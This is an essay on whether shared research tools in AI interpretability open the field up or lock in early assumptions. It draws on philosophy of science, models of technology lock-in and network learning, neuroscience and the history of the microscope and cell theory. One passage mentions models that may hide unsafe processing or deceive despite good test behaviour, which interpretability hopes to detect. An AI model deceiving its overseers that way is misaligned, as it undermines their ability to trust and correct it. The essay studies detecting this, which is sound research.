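# Do shared tools open alignment research up, or fix its assumptions too early?

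## Two views of what a new instrument does to a young science

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it now depends on shared instruments, meaning devices, programs or procedures that produce the observations many researchers reason from. One view is that tools that expose the inner workings of AI models may help alignment advance quickly, as young sciences often have when somebody built a device that showed things nobody had seen before. The other view is that researchers who all adopt an instrument may come to treat the form of its observations as a discovery, when it was a choice. Every instrument presents its observations in a particular form, which its makers chose when nobody knew much about the objects being studied.

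Both views are older than today's AI tools. They come from a long argument, much of it with Thomas Kuhn, about what moves science forward.

### Ideas or tools

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) attacked the picture of science as a growing pile of facts. According to Rees (2012) in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions at Fifty*, Kuhn held that what scientists discover depends largely on the questions they ask, which depend partly on their philosophical commitments. Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for, roughly, the theory, model problems and standards that a scientific community takes for granted while it works. In an introduction quoted in *Ian Hacking introduces Thomas Kuhn fifty years on* (2012), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes how one paradigm replaces another. In normal science, people solve puzzles within a paradigm until serious anomalies bring on a crisis,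 which ends with a new paradigm. The old and new paradigms are not strictly comparable, because even the words they share have changed in meaning.

In a talk that Rickard excerpts in *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, the physicist Freeman Dyson complained that Kuhn had misled a whole generation by writing almost exclusively about concepts and hardly at all about tools. Dyson counted seven concept-driven revolutions in five hundred years (Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein, Freud and quantum mechanics) and about twenty tool-driven ones. His two main examples of the tool-driven kind were Galileo's astronomy, which came from the telescope, and Crick and Watson's biology, which came from X-ray diffraction, a technique for working out a molecule's structure from how it scatters X-rays. He thought new concepts explain old things in new ways, while new tools reveal new things that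 need explaining.

The count is weak evidence, and the contrast between the two effects is more useful. Dyson declined to list his twenty, and the count depends a good deal on how each case is classified. The double helix, for example, could go in either category, because Watson and Crick built a model to fit X-ray evidence.

The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, writing in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, thinks complexity explains why tools matter more in some sciences than in others. Quantum theory can treat the hydrogen molecular ion, which has two nuclei and one electron, but everything larger needs many approximations. Chemists therefore learned most of what they know about molecular structure by measuring it with X-ray diffraction and nuclear magnetic resonance. He expects advances in tools and theory to alternate, so that a field becomes ready for a unifying theory after several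 rounds of new tools. If he is right about complexity, the study of what happens inside large AI models looks like a good place for tools to lead theory.

Jogalekar calls tool-driven revolutions "Galisonian", after Peter Galison, the historian of physics on whom Dyson also drew. The label fits Galison's own position badly, because he explicitly says he does not want to replace older schemes of science with technological determinism. Galison (1988), in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, rejects two such schemes. The logical positivists of the 1920s held that observation continued unbroken while theories changed. Kuhn and others of his time reversed this, putting theory first and arguing that a break in theory also broke the continuity of observation. Galison instead compares science to a brick wall in which theory, experiment and instruments are separate courses whose joints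 do not line up, so a detector can stay in service while the theory changes around it. Sometimes experiment leads, as with high-temperature superconductors, where theory gave such strong reasons to doubt the effect that some experimenters worked without telling their bosses. At other times theory advances without experiment, as string theory did in the 1980s.

Dyson's contrast leaves out the assumptions built into instruments. Galison examines these in *Image and Logic* (1997), which he outlines in the review symposium *What can particle physicists count on?* (1999), by following two families of particle detector. Cloud chambers and bubble chambers gave detailed pictures of a few events, while Geiger counters and spark chambers gave statistics on very many. For decades the two communities had different ideas of what a demonstration was, and they handed those ideas down along with the equipment.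 Galison therefore asks what notion of experiment is built into the objects themselves. A reviewer in *American Scientist* put it more bluntly, writing that the detectors represent in hardware and software what physicists believe about how nature is built.

Dyson wrote in 1999 that "the progress of science requires both new concepts and new tools", a line the philosopher Philipp Haueis quotes in *Exploratory Concept Formation and Tool Development in Neuroscience* (2022). Jogalekar, writing in *Scientific American*, reads Dyson's 2012 essay in *Science* as saying that conceptual and tool-driven revolutions alternate and build on each other.

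### What there is to see inside a neural network

The AI systems in question are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, often after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. An automatic training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by working through many examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. Engineers can see every weight and still not know why the network gives the answers it gives. Interpretability is the attempt to find out why. *Mechanistic* interpretability, the branch that matters most here, looks for the causal machinery inside the network, not just correlations between inputs and outputs.

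Alignment researchers have their own reason to want this. Two models can give the same answers by different routes, and good behaviour in a test may not reveal which route a model took. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes detecting unsafe processing that doesn't show in outward behaviour as a major hope for the field. The most discussed case is deception, which on a standard philosophical definition means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. A transcript of well-behaved answers is poor evidence about intentions. The paper also stresses that it is highly controversial whether present models have intentions at all. The plan to detect deception by examining a model's internals requires the model to have either intentions or something that functions like them.

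Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a photograph makes them produce 2, 0 and 5. The list (2, 0, 5) is the layer's *activation* for that photograph. A *direction* is a list of multipliers, one per neuron, used to combine the neurons' values into a single number. Here, the direction (1, 0, 1) gives 1×2 + 0×0 + 1×5 = 7. A single neuron is also a direction, since (0, 0, 1) gives 5, the value of the third neuron. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons and endless possible directions, most of which presumably have no meaning that people would recognize.

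A *feature*, in the safer usage, is the property of the input that a network is said to represent, such as a curve or a dog's head. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers also use the word for the part of the network that does the representing, whether a neuron or a direction. Philosophers distinguish the *content* (what a representation is about) from the *vehicle* (what carries it). "Which features does this model have?" is a question about contents and "are features directions?" is a question about vehicles, so answering one does not answer the other.

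A *circuit* is a set of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out part of the network's computation.

### "Zoom In"

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied the tool-driven view of science to interpretability. It said that many turning points in science came when a science "zoomed in". Microscopes let people see cells, and cellular biology followed; X-ray crystallography let them see DNA, and the molecular revolution followed. Dyson had used the second example too. By 2020 researchers could make pictures of what activates a single neuron in an image-recognition network, and the paper asked whether deep learning had reached a similar, more modest transition. Most of its work was on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories.

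They then made three claims, on the model of the three that Theodor Schwann had made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong:

1. **Features.** Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can rigorously study and understand.
3. **Universality.** Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

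The best evidence concerned curve detectors, a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. They generated images to excite a neuron as much as possible, and the images were full of curves. They looked at the photographs that excited it most, tested it on synthetic curves, and rotated photographs until it stopped firing and a neighbouring neuron in the family started. They found a curve-detecting procedure in the incoming weights and checked that later neurons used the output in sensible ways, for instance to detect circles. Finally, they set the weights of a new detector by hand, following their explanation, and it behaved much like the original. This last test is demanding because a wrong explanation would probably have produced a bad detector.

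All seven arguments, though, concern whether these particular neurons detect curves. They are much weaker evidence that a whole network consists of such features. For that broader claim, Olah and colleagues relied on thousands of hours of looking at neurons, and they acknowledged gaps. Many of the smaller weights had no known role, and they called their evidence for universality anecdotal. Some neurons, which they called *polysemantic*, responded to several different things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They admitted that such neurons were a major challenge.

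Their explanation was *superposition*. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network could therefore store more features than it has neurons, with some overlap, provided that features sharing neurons rarely occur together. They pointed to InceptionV1, which contains a neuron that detects cars and little else. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

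Olah and colleagues intend the essay's three claims both as empirical claims about networks and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them. Most working hypotheses double as advice in this way. But the empirical claims fail if networks turn out to be built some other way, while the advice fails only if people who follow it stop making progress. If someone finds a behaviour that no tidy set of directions explains, a defender can reply that looking for directions is still the most productive approach. That may be true, but it doesn't support the empirical claim. The advice also affects which evidence researchers collect, since those who treat directions as the units of a network will spend their time examining directions.

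The essay's glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input (one number for each input) and adds that, in the essay, features are directions. This makes the claim that "features correspond to directions" true by definition. The open questions are whether those directions are meaningful, and whether they are the fundamental units or only the easiest ones to read.

In Galison's account, the philosopher Imre Lakatos held that a research program has a hard core, which its members do not give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when something goes wrong. Adjustments are respectable as long as they lead to new discoveries, but the program degenerates once they serve mainly to save the core. Superposition looks like an addition to the belt, made to account for polysemantic neurons. If a neuron fails to match one feature, the feature must lie along some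 other direction. This addition was respectable in 2020 because the car-and-dog case was a new observation that could have turned out differently. But researchers can always propose another direction, and the essay did not specify how many failures would count against the core.

Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability, where people did not agree on the objects of study, the methods or how to evaluate a result. They hoped small circuits could serve as an epistemic foundation, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Their microscope analogy resembles Dyson's view of science, but they proposed a paradigm along with it. They also say that zooming in changes what the objects of inquiry are. A believer in tools sees this as the birth of a field, while a sceptic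 sees that the field's assumptions were introduced at the same time.

### How an assumption comes back as a finding

The sceptic argues, roughly, that an instrument returns only the type of result it searches for, such as directions or small circuits. Researchers collect these results, name them and build on them, and after some years there are thousands. On this view, even thousands of results are very weak evidence that networks are made of that sort of thing, however overwhelming they look, because the program would have returned results of that type anyway.

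This does not show that the assumption is false or even unwise, since every measurement assumes something. The test is whether any result could have come out differently if the assumption were wrong. For the direction claim and the small-circuit claim, that depends on the particular experiments.

Williams and colleagues find the pattern in current practice. They write that a core working assumption of mechanistic interpretability, though not a universal one, is that networks are mechanisms whose basic components are features. Researchers treat the choice of how to divide a network into parts as purely empirical, but unexamined ideas about what makes a good explanation may be guiding the work. A favourite metaphor in the field, of carving networks "at their joints", implies that there is one correct set of joints. Biologists study organs, cells or ion channels depending on what they want to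 explain, and no level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would therefore judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

That seems right, but it is less reassuring for alignment researchers than for others. One good direction may be enough to steer a model's output. But someone who wants assurance that a model is not hiding anything needs to know what the decomposition leaves out, and a tool that returns only one type of answer is poorly suited to showing that.

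Neuroscience offers an example of both the trap and a way out of it. The philosopher John Bickle has argued that new tools drive change in the field and that tool development "comes first", fairly independently of theory. Haueis replies that tools and concepts often develop together, and his main example is the frog's eye.

In the early 1950s physiologists studied the frog's visual neurons by shining small spots of light on the retina. This method rests on the assumption that the cells signal changes of brightness at points in the visual field. Physiologists sorted the cells by whether they responded when a light went on, when it went off, or both. An experimenter who only switches spots on and off can learn little else. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues argued that laws found in this way "may be true and yet, in a sense, be misleading". They moved many kinds of object across the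 frog's view and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve with a new kind of electrode. One group of fibres, the "bug detectors", responded to small, dark, convex shapes. These fibres fired strongly when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object in front of a photograph of the frog's habitat, but not when they moved the photograph itself.

Dyson could count the frog experiments by Lettvin's group as support for his view, since they involved a new electrode and a new thing to explain. But the electrode alone would not have been enough, because if the group had used only spots of light as stimuli, it would have recorded more accurately while still running the wrong experiment. The group needed both a new idea of what to show the frog and equipment good enough to act on it.

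"Bug detector" later grew into the general concept of a "feature detector", a sensory neuron that responds to some perceptually significant event. According to Haueis, this concept set the agenda for later theory and cemented recording from single neurons as electrophysiologists' main tool for studying cognition. The group that had escaped one built-in assumption had therefore introduced another. *Zoom In* describes some of its own tests, including the synthetic images, as classic methods from visual neuroscience.

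Bickle's defenders can answer that the tool still came before the concept. Haueis thinks this leads to a regress, in which there is always an earlier concept and then an earlier tool. The concept of an ion channel supposedly depended on the patch clamp, a device of the 1970s, but Hodgkin and Huxley had already proposed it in 1952. They relied on the voltage clamp, an earlier device whose inventor had relied on an equation that treats the nerve as an electrical cable. Haueis does not claim that every tool depends on a new concept, only that neither tools nor concepts have priority in general. The evidence, a handful of episodes from one science, can support about that much.

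Haueis also says that a concept can succeed by identifying a cause characteristic of the mechanism under study or by proving usable far beyond the experiment it came from, and that it can do one without the other. The "default mode network", a set of brain areas whose activity rises and falls together in a resting subject, has turned up in studies of mind-wandering, memory, autism, depression and much else, and it helped to create a subfield. But Haueis says there is still no agreed description of what the network does that would explain why it appears in all these places, so its wide use doesn't show that anyone has found the mechanism.

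### A program, a method and a frame

When people say that a tool has "taken over" a field, they may mean its program, its method or its research frame. The *program* is a particular piece of software or equipment, such as the code that draws a picture of what excites a neuron. The *method* is the procedure for using the program and reading the result. Haueis counts both as parts of a tool, since a device is useless without instructions. The *research frame* is the set of assumptions about what the objects of study are and what counts as a result. In *Zoom In*, the seven tests for a curve detector belong to the method, and the claims that features are the units and that circuits connect them belong to the frame.

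Any of these can become fixed while the others change, just as the joints in Galison's wall don't line up. Lettvin's group improved the electrode, replaced the spots of light and rejected the point-by-point theory of vision, but kept recording from one fibre at a time. An interpretability team can likewise rewrite all its software and still look for directions. It can also keep the software but stop believing that directions are the basic units, and use them only because they are convenient.

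What counts as evidence of harm depends on whether a field has fixed its program, its method or its frame. If everyone uses the same program, the harm may be no more than some duplicated bugs, and researchers can switch to a better program. A fixed method narrows the range of observations researchers make. A fixed frame is harder to notice because researchers also use it to judge whether a new program is better. Frequent changes of software are therefore weak evidence that a field's frame is open to revision.

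## How a shared tool can hold a research community back

A research community can get stuck with an inferior tool even when every member chooses sensibly. Two simple models show how this could happen. In one, from economics, each user makes a tool more useful to the next, so an early lead tends to grow. In the other, from the philosophy of science, researchers share honest results, but a run of unlucky ones can lead them all to stop testing the better method.

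### Choosing what others have chosen

The economist Brian Arthur studied *increasing returns*, where a technology becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it. Economists more often assumed diminishing returns. The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* gives the example of Norway, where good hydroelectric sites are limited, so hydropower gets costlier as it expands and ends up sharing the market with petroleum. Arthur modeled increasing returns in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

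Suppose two research tools, A and B, do the same job. Researchers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever tool is worth more to them at that moment and then keeps it. Half of them, the R group, have work that suits A. With no other users, A is worth 10 to them and B is worth 8. For the other half, the S group, A is worth 8 and B is worth 10. Each earlier adopter of a tool adds 0.1 to its value for everyone who comes later, perhaps by fixing a bug or writing a guide. If nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters, a member of the S group gets:

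- 8 + 0.1 × nA from tool A
- 10 + 0.1 × nB from tool B

Tool A is therefore the better choice for them when nA − nB is greater than (10 − 8) / 0.1, which is 20.

Early on, everybody picks their own group's favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random with each choice. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, S researchers pick it too, so its lead keeps growing and everybody afterwards picks A. If B gets more than 20 ahead, R researchers likewise start picking B. This is *lock-in*, where the community keeps a tool because others use it, even if a better one is available.

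Lock-in is certain in this model because a lead that changes at random eventually reaches one of the two limits. The order in which people arrive decides which tool wins. Lock-in takes 441 adopters on average (21 × 21), if people settle ties in favour of their own group's tool. Each tool starts with a 50% chance of winning. A 10-user lead for A, which one well-attended workshop could produce, raises its chance to 31/42, or about 74%.

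In this example neither outcome is much of a loss, because the tools improve at the same rate and suit equal numbers of people. The result can be much worse when the rates differ. Suppose everybody gets 10 from A and 8 from B at the start, and each adopter adds 0.1 to A but would add 0.2 to B. The first researcher picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 100 adopters, A is worth 20 to the next person. If those 100 people had all used B, it would be worth 28. But B has no users, so it is still worth 8, and choosing A is still sensible.

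At that stage, a small incentive to use B no longer helps. The next researcher would choose B only if somebody made it more attractive by over 12, and the gap grows with every new user of A. Arthur warned that governments face the same problem, because small subsidies have no effect and a large one can drive out the other technology. He suggested that a central authority could instead pay people to adopt and explore promising but unpopular technologies. A research funder could do this fairly cheaply.

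He also drew a lesson for historians, who tend to look for why a winning technology was superior. That makes sense under constant or diminishing returns, where small accidents average out, but under increasing returns a technology may be superior *because* people adopted it. So the number of papers that use a research tool is weak evidence that it was the right tool to develop.

The model's adopters choose once and for life, which is an exaggeration for researchers, who can run two tools on the same data or switch for the next project. Arthur also notes that two technologies can share a market if their improvements level off. But he assumes that the technologies are open to everybody and that no owner sets a price, which fits free research software better than it fits most commercial products.

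### The keyboard dispute

Arthur's example of an inefficient winner was the QWERTY keyboard. In his account, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that an alphabetical layout made his typewriter jam. He rearranged the letters so that in most words the typing bars came up from different directions. Employers then bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in 1932 and reportedly 35% faster, never displaced it.

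In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the records of typing experiments and other evidence, and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason magazine, separates two claims that people make with such stories: that the past influences the future, which hardly anyone would dispute, and that the past locks us into choices that are no longer appropriate.

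This dispute doesn't affect Arthur's mathematical result that an inferior technology *can* win under certain assumptions. QWERTY is the best-known supposed example of this happening. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, it may only show that people keep a standard when they have little to gain by leaving it. Anyone who says that a field has locked in a bad tool therefore needs separate evidence that another tool is better.

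Such evidence is hard to get because nobody has developed the neglected tool as fully. Arthur faced this problem when he argued that steam cars might have been preferable to petrol ones if engineers had developed them properly. He cited a 1970 study for NASA which concluded that a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel, but he also advised caution about such engineering claims. A sceptic about a popular research tool is usually in a similar position, comparing a finished program with a rough idea of what somebody might have built instead.

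### A run of bad luck

Arthur's adopters know what each tool is worth when they choose, but researchers often have to find out by using the tools, so what they learn depends on which ones they try. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this situation using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

He starts with four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the standard one. They already know how well the standard treatment works, and further work on it reveals nothing about the new one. Their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is best, so only the two with estimates above 50% try the new one.

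Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both trials go slightly against it. All four agree that a result like this has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says that somebody who started at probability p should move, after one such result, to:

0.4p / (0.4p + 0.6(1 − p))

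The arithmetic is easier with odds, meaning the probability that the treatment is better divided by the probability that it is worse. Each bad result multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so two multiply them by four ninths. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, about 1.94, and ends with about 0.86, a probability of 46%.

| Starting belief that the new treatment is better | After one bad result | After both bad results |
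|---|---|---|
| 33% | 25% | 18% |
| 49% | 39% | 30% |
| 51% | 41% | 32% |
| 66% | 56% | 46% |

Once the four have shared their results, everybody's confidence in the new treatment is below 50% and they all stop trying it. Only further trials of it could change their minds, so they never return to it. Even though the new treatment is better, two bad results in a row still have a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had known only their own result, they would have been 56% confident and run another trial. One good result would then have raised their confidence back to 66%.

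Zollman then simulated larger groups in which the new method was always better. In some groups, everybody saw everybody's results (a *complete* network). In others, the researchers sat in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results (a *cycle*). Across 10,000 runs for each group size, groups in a cycle reached the right answer more often, but those in a complete network were much faster when they succeeded. Groups in a ring with one extra-connected member fell between the two in both reliability and speed. He also checked every possible network of three to six researchers and found the same trade-off.

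Sparse networks do better because a misleading result stays local, so somebody elsewhere keeps testing the better method. Zollman found that when only one person in a group of six was still using the new method, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network of that size to have nobody using it a round later. He suggested that the choice of "experimental techniques and apparatus" may follow a similar pattern.

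In a 2010 version of the model, researchers start out unsure about the success rates of both methods. For each method, they have two numbers, α and β, which act like counts of imaginary past successes and failures. After s successes in n trials, α becomes α + s and β becomes β + n − s, and the estimated success rate is α / (α + β). A researcher who starts with α = 2 and β = 2 and then sees 3 successes in 10 trials has an estimate of 5/14, or 36%. If the other method's estimate is higher, they switch. A group that has dropped a method gets no more data on it, so if bad luck made the estimate too low, it stays too low.

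### How hard the choice has to be

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that sparse communication helps only in a small part of that range. The simulations therefore don't support a general rule that scientists should talk to each other less.

In Zollman's simulations, the standard method worked 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%, a difference that is very hard to detect with the 1,000 trials each researcher ran per round. A researcher using the better method would get fewer than 500 successes in about 46% of rounds, making that method look worse than the standard one. If the better method worked 52.5% of the time, this would happen in only about 5% of rounds. With groups of ten, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points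 when the better method worked 51% of the time, and had disappeared at 52.5%.

Larger groups also made fewer mistakes. With 100 researchers and Zollman's own success rates, researchers in the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs, after 20 rounds on average. Those in the cycle found it every time but took 1,977 rounds, a delay few real research communities would accept for such a small gain in reliability.

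Sparse communication helps when the community is small, the samples are small and the methods are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They would rather have some researchers keep exploring the method that looks worse, or have the field require more data before dropping a method. They also think these models are too simple for anyone to tell which real communities they describe.

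Choosing between two research tools is much easier when researchers can check the answers. On a task with known answers, a few trials may show which tool is better, and then it hardly matters how researchers communicate with each other. Without known answers, even a much better tool can produce results that look about as convincing as the other tool's. A large field may not protect a neglected method either, because that protection depends on how many independent tests the method gets, which can be very few even in a field with thousands of members.

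Later work emphasizes variety instead of silence. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that sparse networks, noisy communication and people's reluctance to change their habits all help in the same way, by keeping several solutions under consideration while a group decides. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that if all scientists perform the same tests, they may miss what other tests would show, but also that a community can do harm by taking too long to agree on a successful theory.

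### What the parameters mean for research software

Neither model is about software, but most of their parameters have a rough counterpart in it.

| Feature of research software | Arthur's model | Zollman's model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared code | A larger gain from each earlier adopter | More trials per round, but errors that are no longer independent |
| Tutorials | A higher starting value for newcomers | Higher initial confidence in the tool |
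| Trained newcomers | More arrivals who already prefer the tool | More people who begin by using it |
| Comparable results | A larger gain from each earlier adopter | More links between researchers |

Of these, trained newcomers may matter most. Arthur's basic model assumes that equal numbers of people prefer tools A and B. If 55% of arrivals prefer A instead, the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A a more than 98% chance of winning in the worked example. When the majority prefers A because their work requires it, A's win has little to do with chance. But students often prefer a tool because their supervisors taught it to them, and then the tool's early lead creates the majority that makes it win.

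Shared code adds a risk that Zollman's model leaves out. His 16% chance of two bad results applies only if the results are independent. If both researchers had run the same faulty program, and the fault alone decided the result, the chance would be 40%. The second result would also add no information, yet colleagues who didn't know about the fault would count it as a confirmation.

*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that a railway gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its neighbours use the same one. A shared research tool works similarly because it makes results comparable. Researchers whose results nobody else can compare with their own will find it harder to publish or get help. This comparability can spread an unlucky choice of tool, though it also lets other people catch mistakes.

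Both models also assume that people can tell how well a tool has worked. That is reasonable for a drug, because patients recover or they don't, but less reasonable for a tool that comes with a research frame that defines success. A rival tool that produces a different kind of result will then seem to fail. More trials and better communication won't correct this, because researchers judge every new report by the same standard.

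### Kuhn's case for commitment

Kuhn thought commitment to a shared tool was useful in itself, not just a drawback scientists accept for convenience. In his 1963 essay "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" he argued that commitment makes anomalies visible, because scientists with firm expectations about an experiment notice when it produces something else. His chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, in *Structure*, starts from the puzzle that scientific research keeps uncovering new phenomena even though normal science doesn't aim at novelty and finds none when it is successful.

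The argument applies quite well to software. If fifty teams use one program with the same settings and one team gets a strange result, the others can check it, and they have some reason to think it comes from what they are studying. If every team had its own program, people could attribute almost any strange result to a difference in method.

Kuhn's view is also closer to Zollman's model than it first appears, because the four doctors lacked a stubborn researcher who would keep testing a method after two bad results. But stubbornness helps in the model only if some people are stubborn about the unpopular method. When everybody commits to the same method, nobody collects the data that would show it to be worse.

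Researchers must also commit to something that can visibly fail. The early physiologists who studied the frog's eye had a shared method and definite expectations, but they tested it with spots of light, which were unlikely to reveal a surprise such as a "bug detector".

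## The microscope and cell theory

*Zoom In* covers the history of the microscope in a sentence and fairly credits the first sight of cells to Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* (1665). But Theodor Schwann did not publish his cell theory until 1839. Between the two books, and for some time afterwards, microscopists reported seeing many things that weren't there.

### A slow start

Hooke looked at thin slices of cork and saw rows of little empty boxes, which he named cells. They were the walls of dead plant cells, and nothing about them suggested that he had found the basic unit of living things.

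Hacking writes in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, that instruments barely improved after Hooke and few discoveries followed the first exciting ones. The microscope became a toy for well-off English people, who bought it with a box of ready-mounted specimens because only experts could see anything without these. The box might cost more than the microscope. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of histology (the study of tissues), would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. He complained that when people observe in obscurity, each sees in his own way.

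Bichat had good reason, because a simple lens blurs the image in two ways. In *chromatic aberration*, the lens focuses red and blue light at different distances, so a sharp red image lies on top of a blue smear. In *spherical aberration*, it focuses rays from its edge and its middle at different distances, which blurs the image even in light of one colour. Telescope makers had corrected chromatic aberration by 1760 by combining two kinds of glass, but the much smaller lenses of a microscope were harder to correct. According to Hacking, nobody tried very hard, because Newton had written that the correction was physically impossible.

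Hacking also says that microscopists discovered few truly memorable facts until after 1860. That seems too harsh, and he admits that his assessment is subjective. The naturalist Abraham Trembley watched single-celled animals divide in 1744, and both Schwann's theory and most of the work that corrected it came before 1860. Still, the microscope existed for a long time before anyone built a science of cells on it. Someone who thinks new tools cause scientific revolutions can reply that the early microscope wasn't good enough, and that the revolution came soon after somebody improved it. The dates fit this explanation fairly well.

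### The globules

In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that all the tissues he had examined consisted of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across. If he was right, the whole animal body was built from a single kind of unit.

Bracegirdle (1977), in *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, attributes the result entirely to inadequate lenses. Makers tried to reduce blur by putting a small aperture behind the lens to block the rays from its edge. But light spreads out, or diffracts, when it passes through a small opening, so the image of each point becomes a little disc. The size of that disc depends on the lens and the light, not the specimen, so diffraction probably explains why every tissue seemed to contain globules of the same size, the uniformity that made the discovery look important.

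J. J. Lister, a London wine merchant, worked on microscopes in his spare time. He found that a lens corrected for colour has two positions where spherical aberration is very small. If an image formed at one of these positions also lies at such a position for a second lens, the second lens can magnify it further without adding blur. Lister presented this method to the Royal Society in 1830, but he had already been using such lenses for research. In 1827 he and the physician Thomas Hodgkin published *Notice of some microscopic observations of the blood and animal tissues*. They described red blood cells as discs hollowed on both sides and found fibres in muscle where Milne-Edwards had found globules.

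Bracegirdle tested a microscope that James Smith made for Lister in 1826. X-rays showed that its surviving objective, the lens unit nearest the specimen, had one group of three lenses, arranged much like François Beeldsnijder's of about 1791. The surviving objective did not use Lister's new method. Bracegirdle assumes that Lister also had a stronger objective, now lost.

Even the surviving one was good enough to cast doubt on the globules. Its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light it collects, is 0.16. By a formula that the physicist Ernst Abbe worked out decades later, the finest spacing a microscope can separate is roughly the wavelength of the light divided by twice this number. For green light, that gives:

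0.00055 mm / (2 × 0.16) ≈ 0.0017 mm

This is about half the width of one of Milne-Edwards's globules. Bracegirdle photographed muscle through the objective, and the muscle's stripes came out clearly. He used a modern stained specimen with much more contrast than anything Hodgkin and Lister had, but he thinks they would still have seen the stripes.

The lens explains what Milne-Edwards saw better than why people believed him. According to *Fibres, Globules, Cells*, an article on William Blake and biology, eighteenth-century anatomists were already looking for the elementary unit of living matter, which some thought was a fibre and others a globule. Anyone who expected globules had little reason to suspect that the microscope was producing them. Some of the small round bodies were also real, but misidentified. Botanists of the period often mistook starch grains for young cells.

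The debate over the globules continued long after Lister's better lens appeared. Milne-Edwards had modified his conclusions soon after 1823, but others were still seriously debating in the 1860s whether the globules they saw were real. Lister's lens made it possible to check the claim, but people still had to get a good microscope and use it. Bracegirdle says instruments suitable for serious work were easy to buy by 1840.

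### What Schwann claimed

Before Schwann, anatomists sorted the smallest parts of animals by shape, into fibres, cells, tubes, globules and so on. Schwann said this classification belonged to natural history and expressed no physiological idea. He proposed that all these parts develop from cells, as the botanist Matthias Schleiden had argued for plants in 1838.

*Zoom In* lists three claims by Schwann as the model for its own:

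1. The cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organization in living things.
2. The cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms.
3. Cells form by *free-cell formation*, much as crystals do.

Olah and colleagues took this list from biology textbooks and say they could not trace the original source of the translation. Maienschein (2023) calls the standard story of cell theory a myth, because it credits cells with more agency and more properties of life than Schleiden and Schwann did. Dröscher (2026), in *Of atoms, bricks and cells*, argues that neither man thought of cells as building blocks, and that nineteenth-century critics made up the comparison to discredit cell theory. If she is right, the second claim on the list comes partly from Schwann's opponents.

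Biologists kept the claim that cells are the units of life but replaced most of Schwann's account of what a cell is. *The Cell and Protoplasm as Container, Object, and Substance, 1835–1861* (Liu, 2017) shows that Schleiden and Schwann thought of a cell as a container, defined by its boundary. In 1861 Max Schultze redefined it as a clump of protoplasm (the living substance) with a nucleus inside. By 1896 the biologist Edmund Wilson was asking students to stop using the word "cell", since a living cell isn't a hollow chamber with solid walls.

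Biologists later abandoned the theory of free-cell formation. Baker's 1953 history, *The Cell-theory*, describes Schwann's version, in which new cells arise in a structureless substance, the *cytoblastema*, which in animals usually lies outside existing cells. A small body, the nucleolus, appears first. Granules collect around it and become a nucleus. The nucleus grows, a layer of material settles on it, and the outside of this layer becomes the cell's wall. Fluid then fills the space between the wall and the nucleus. In most cases the nucleus finally disappears.

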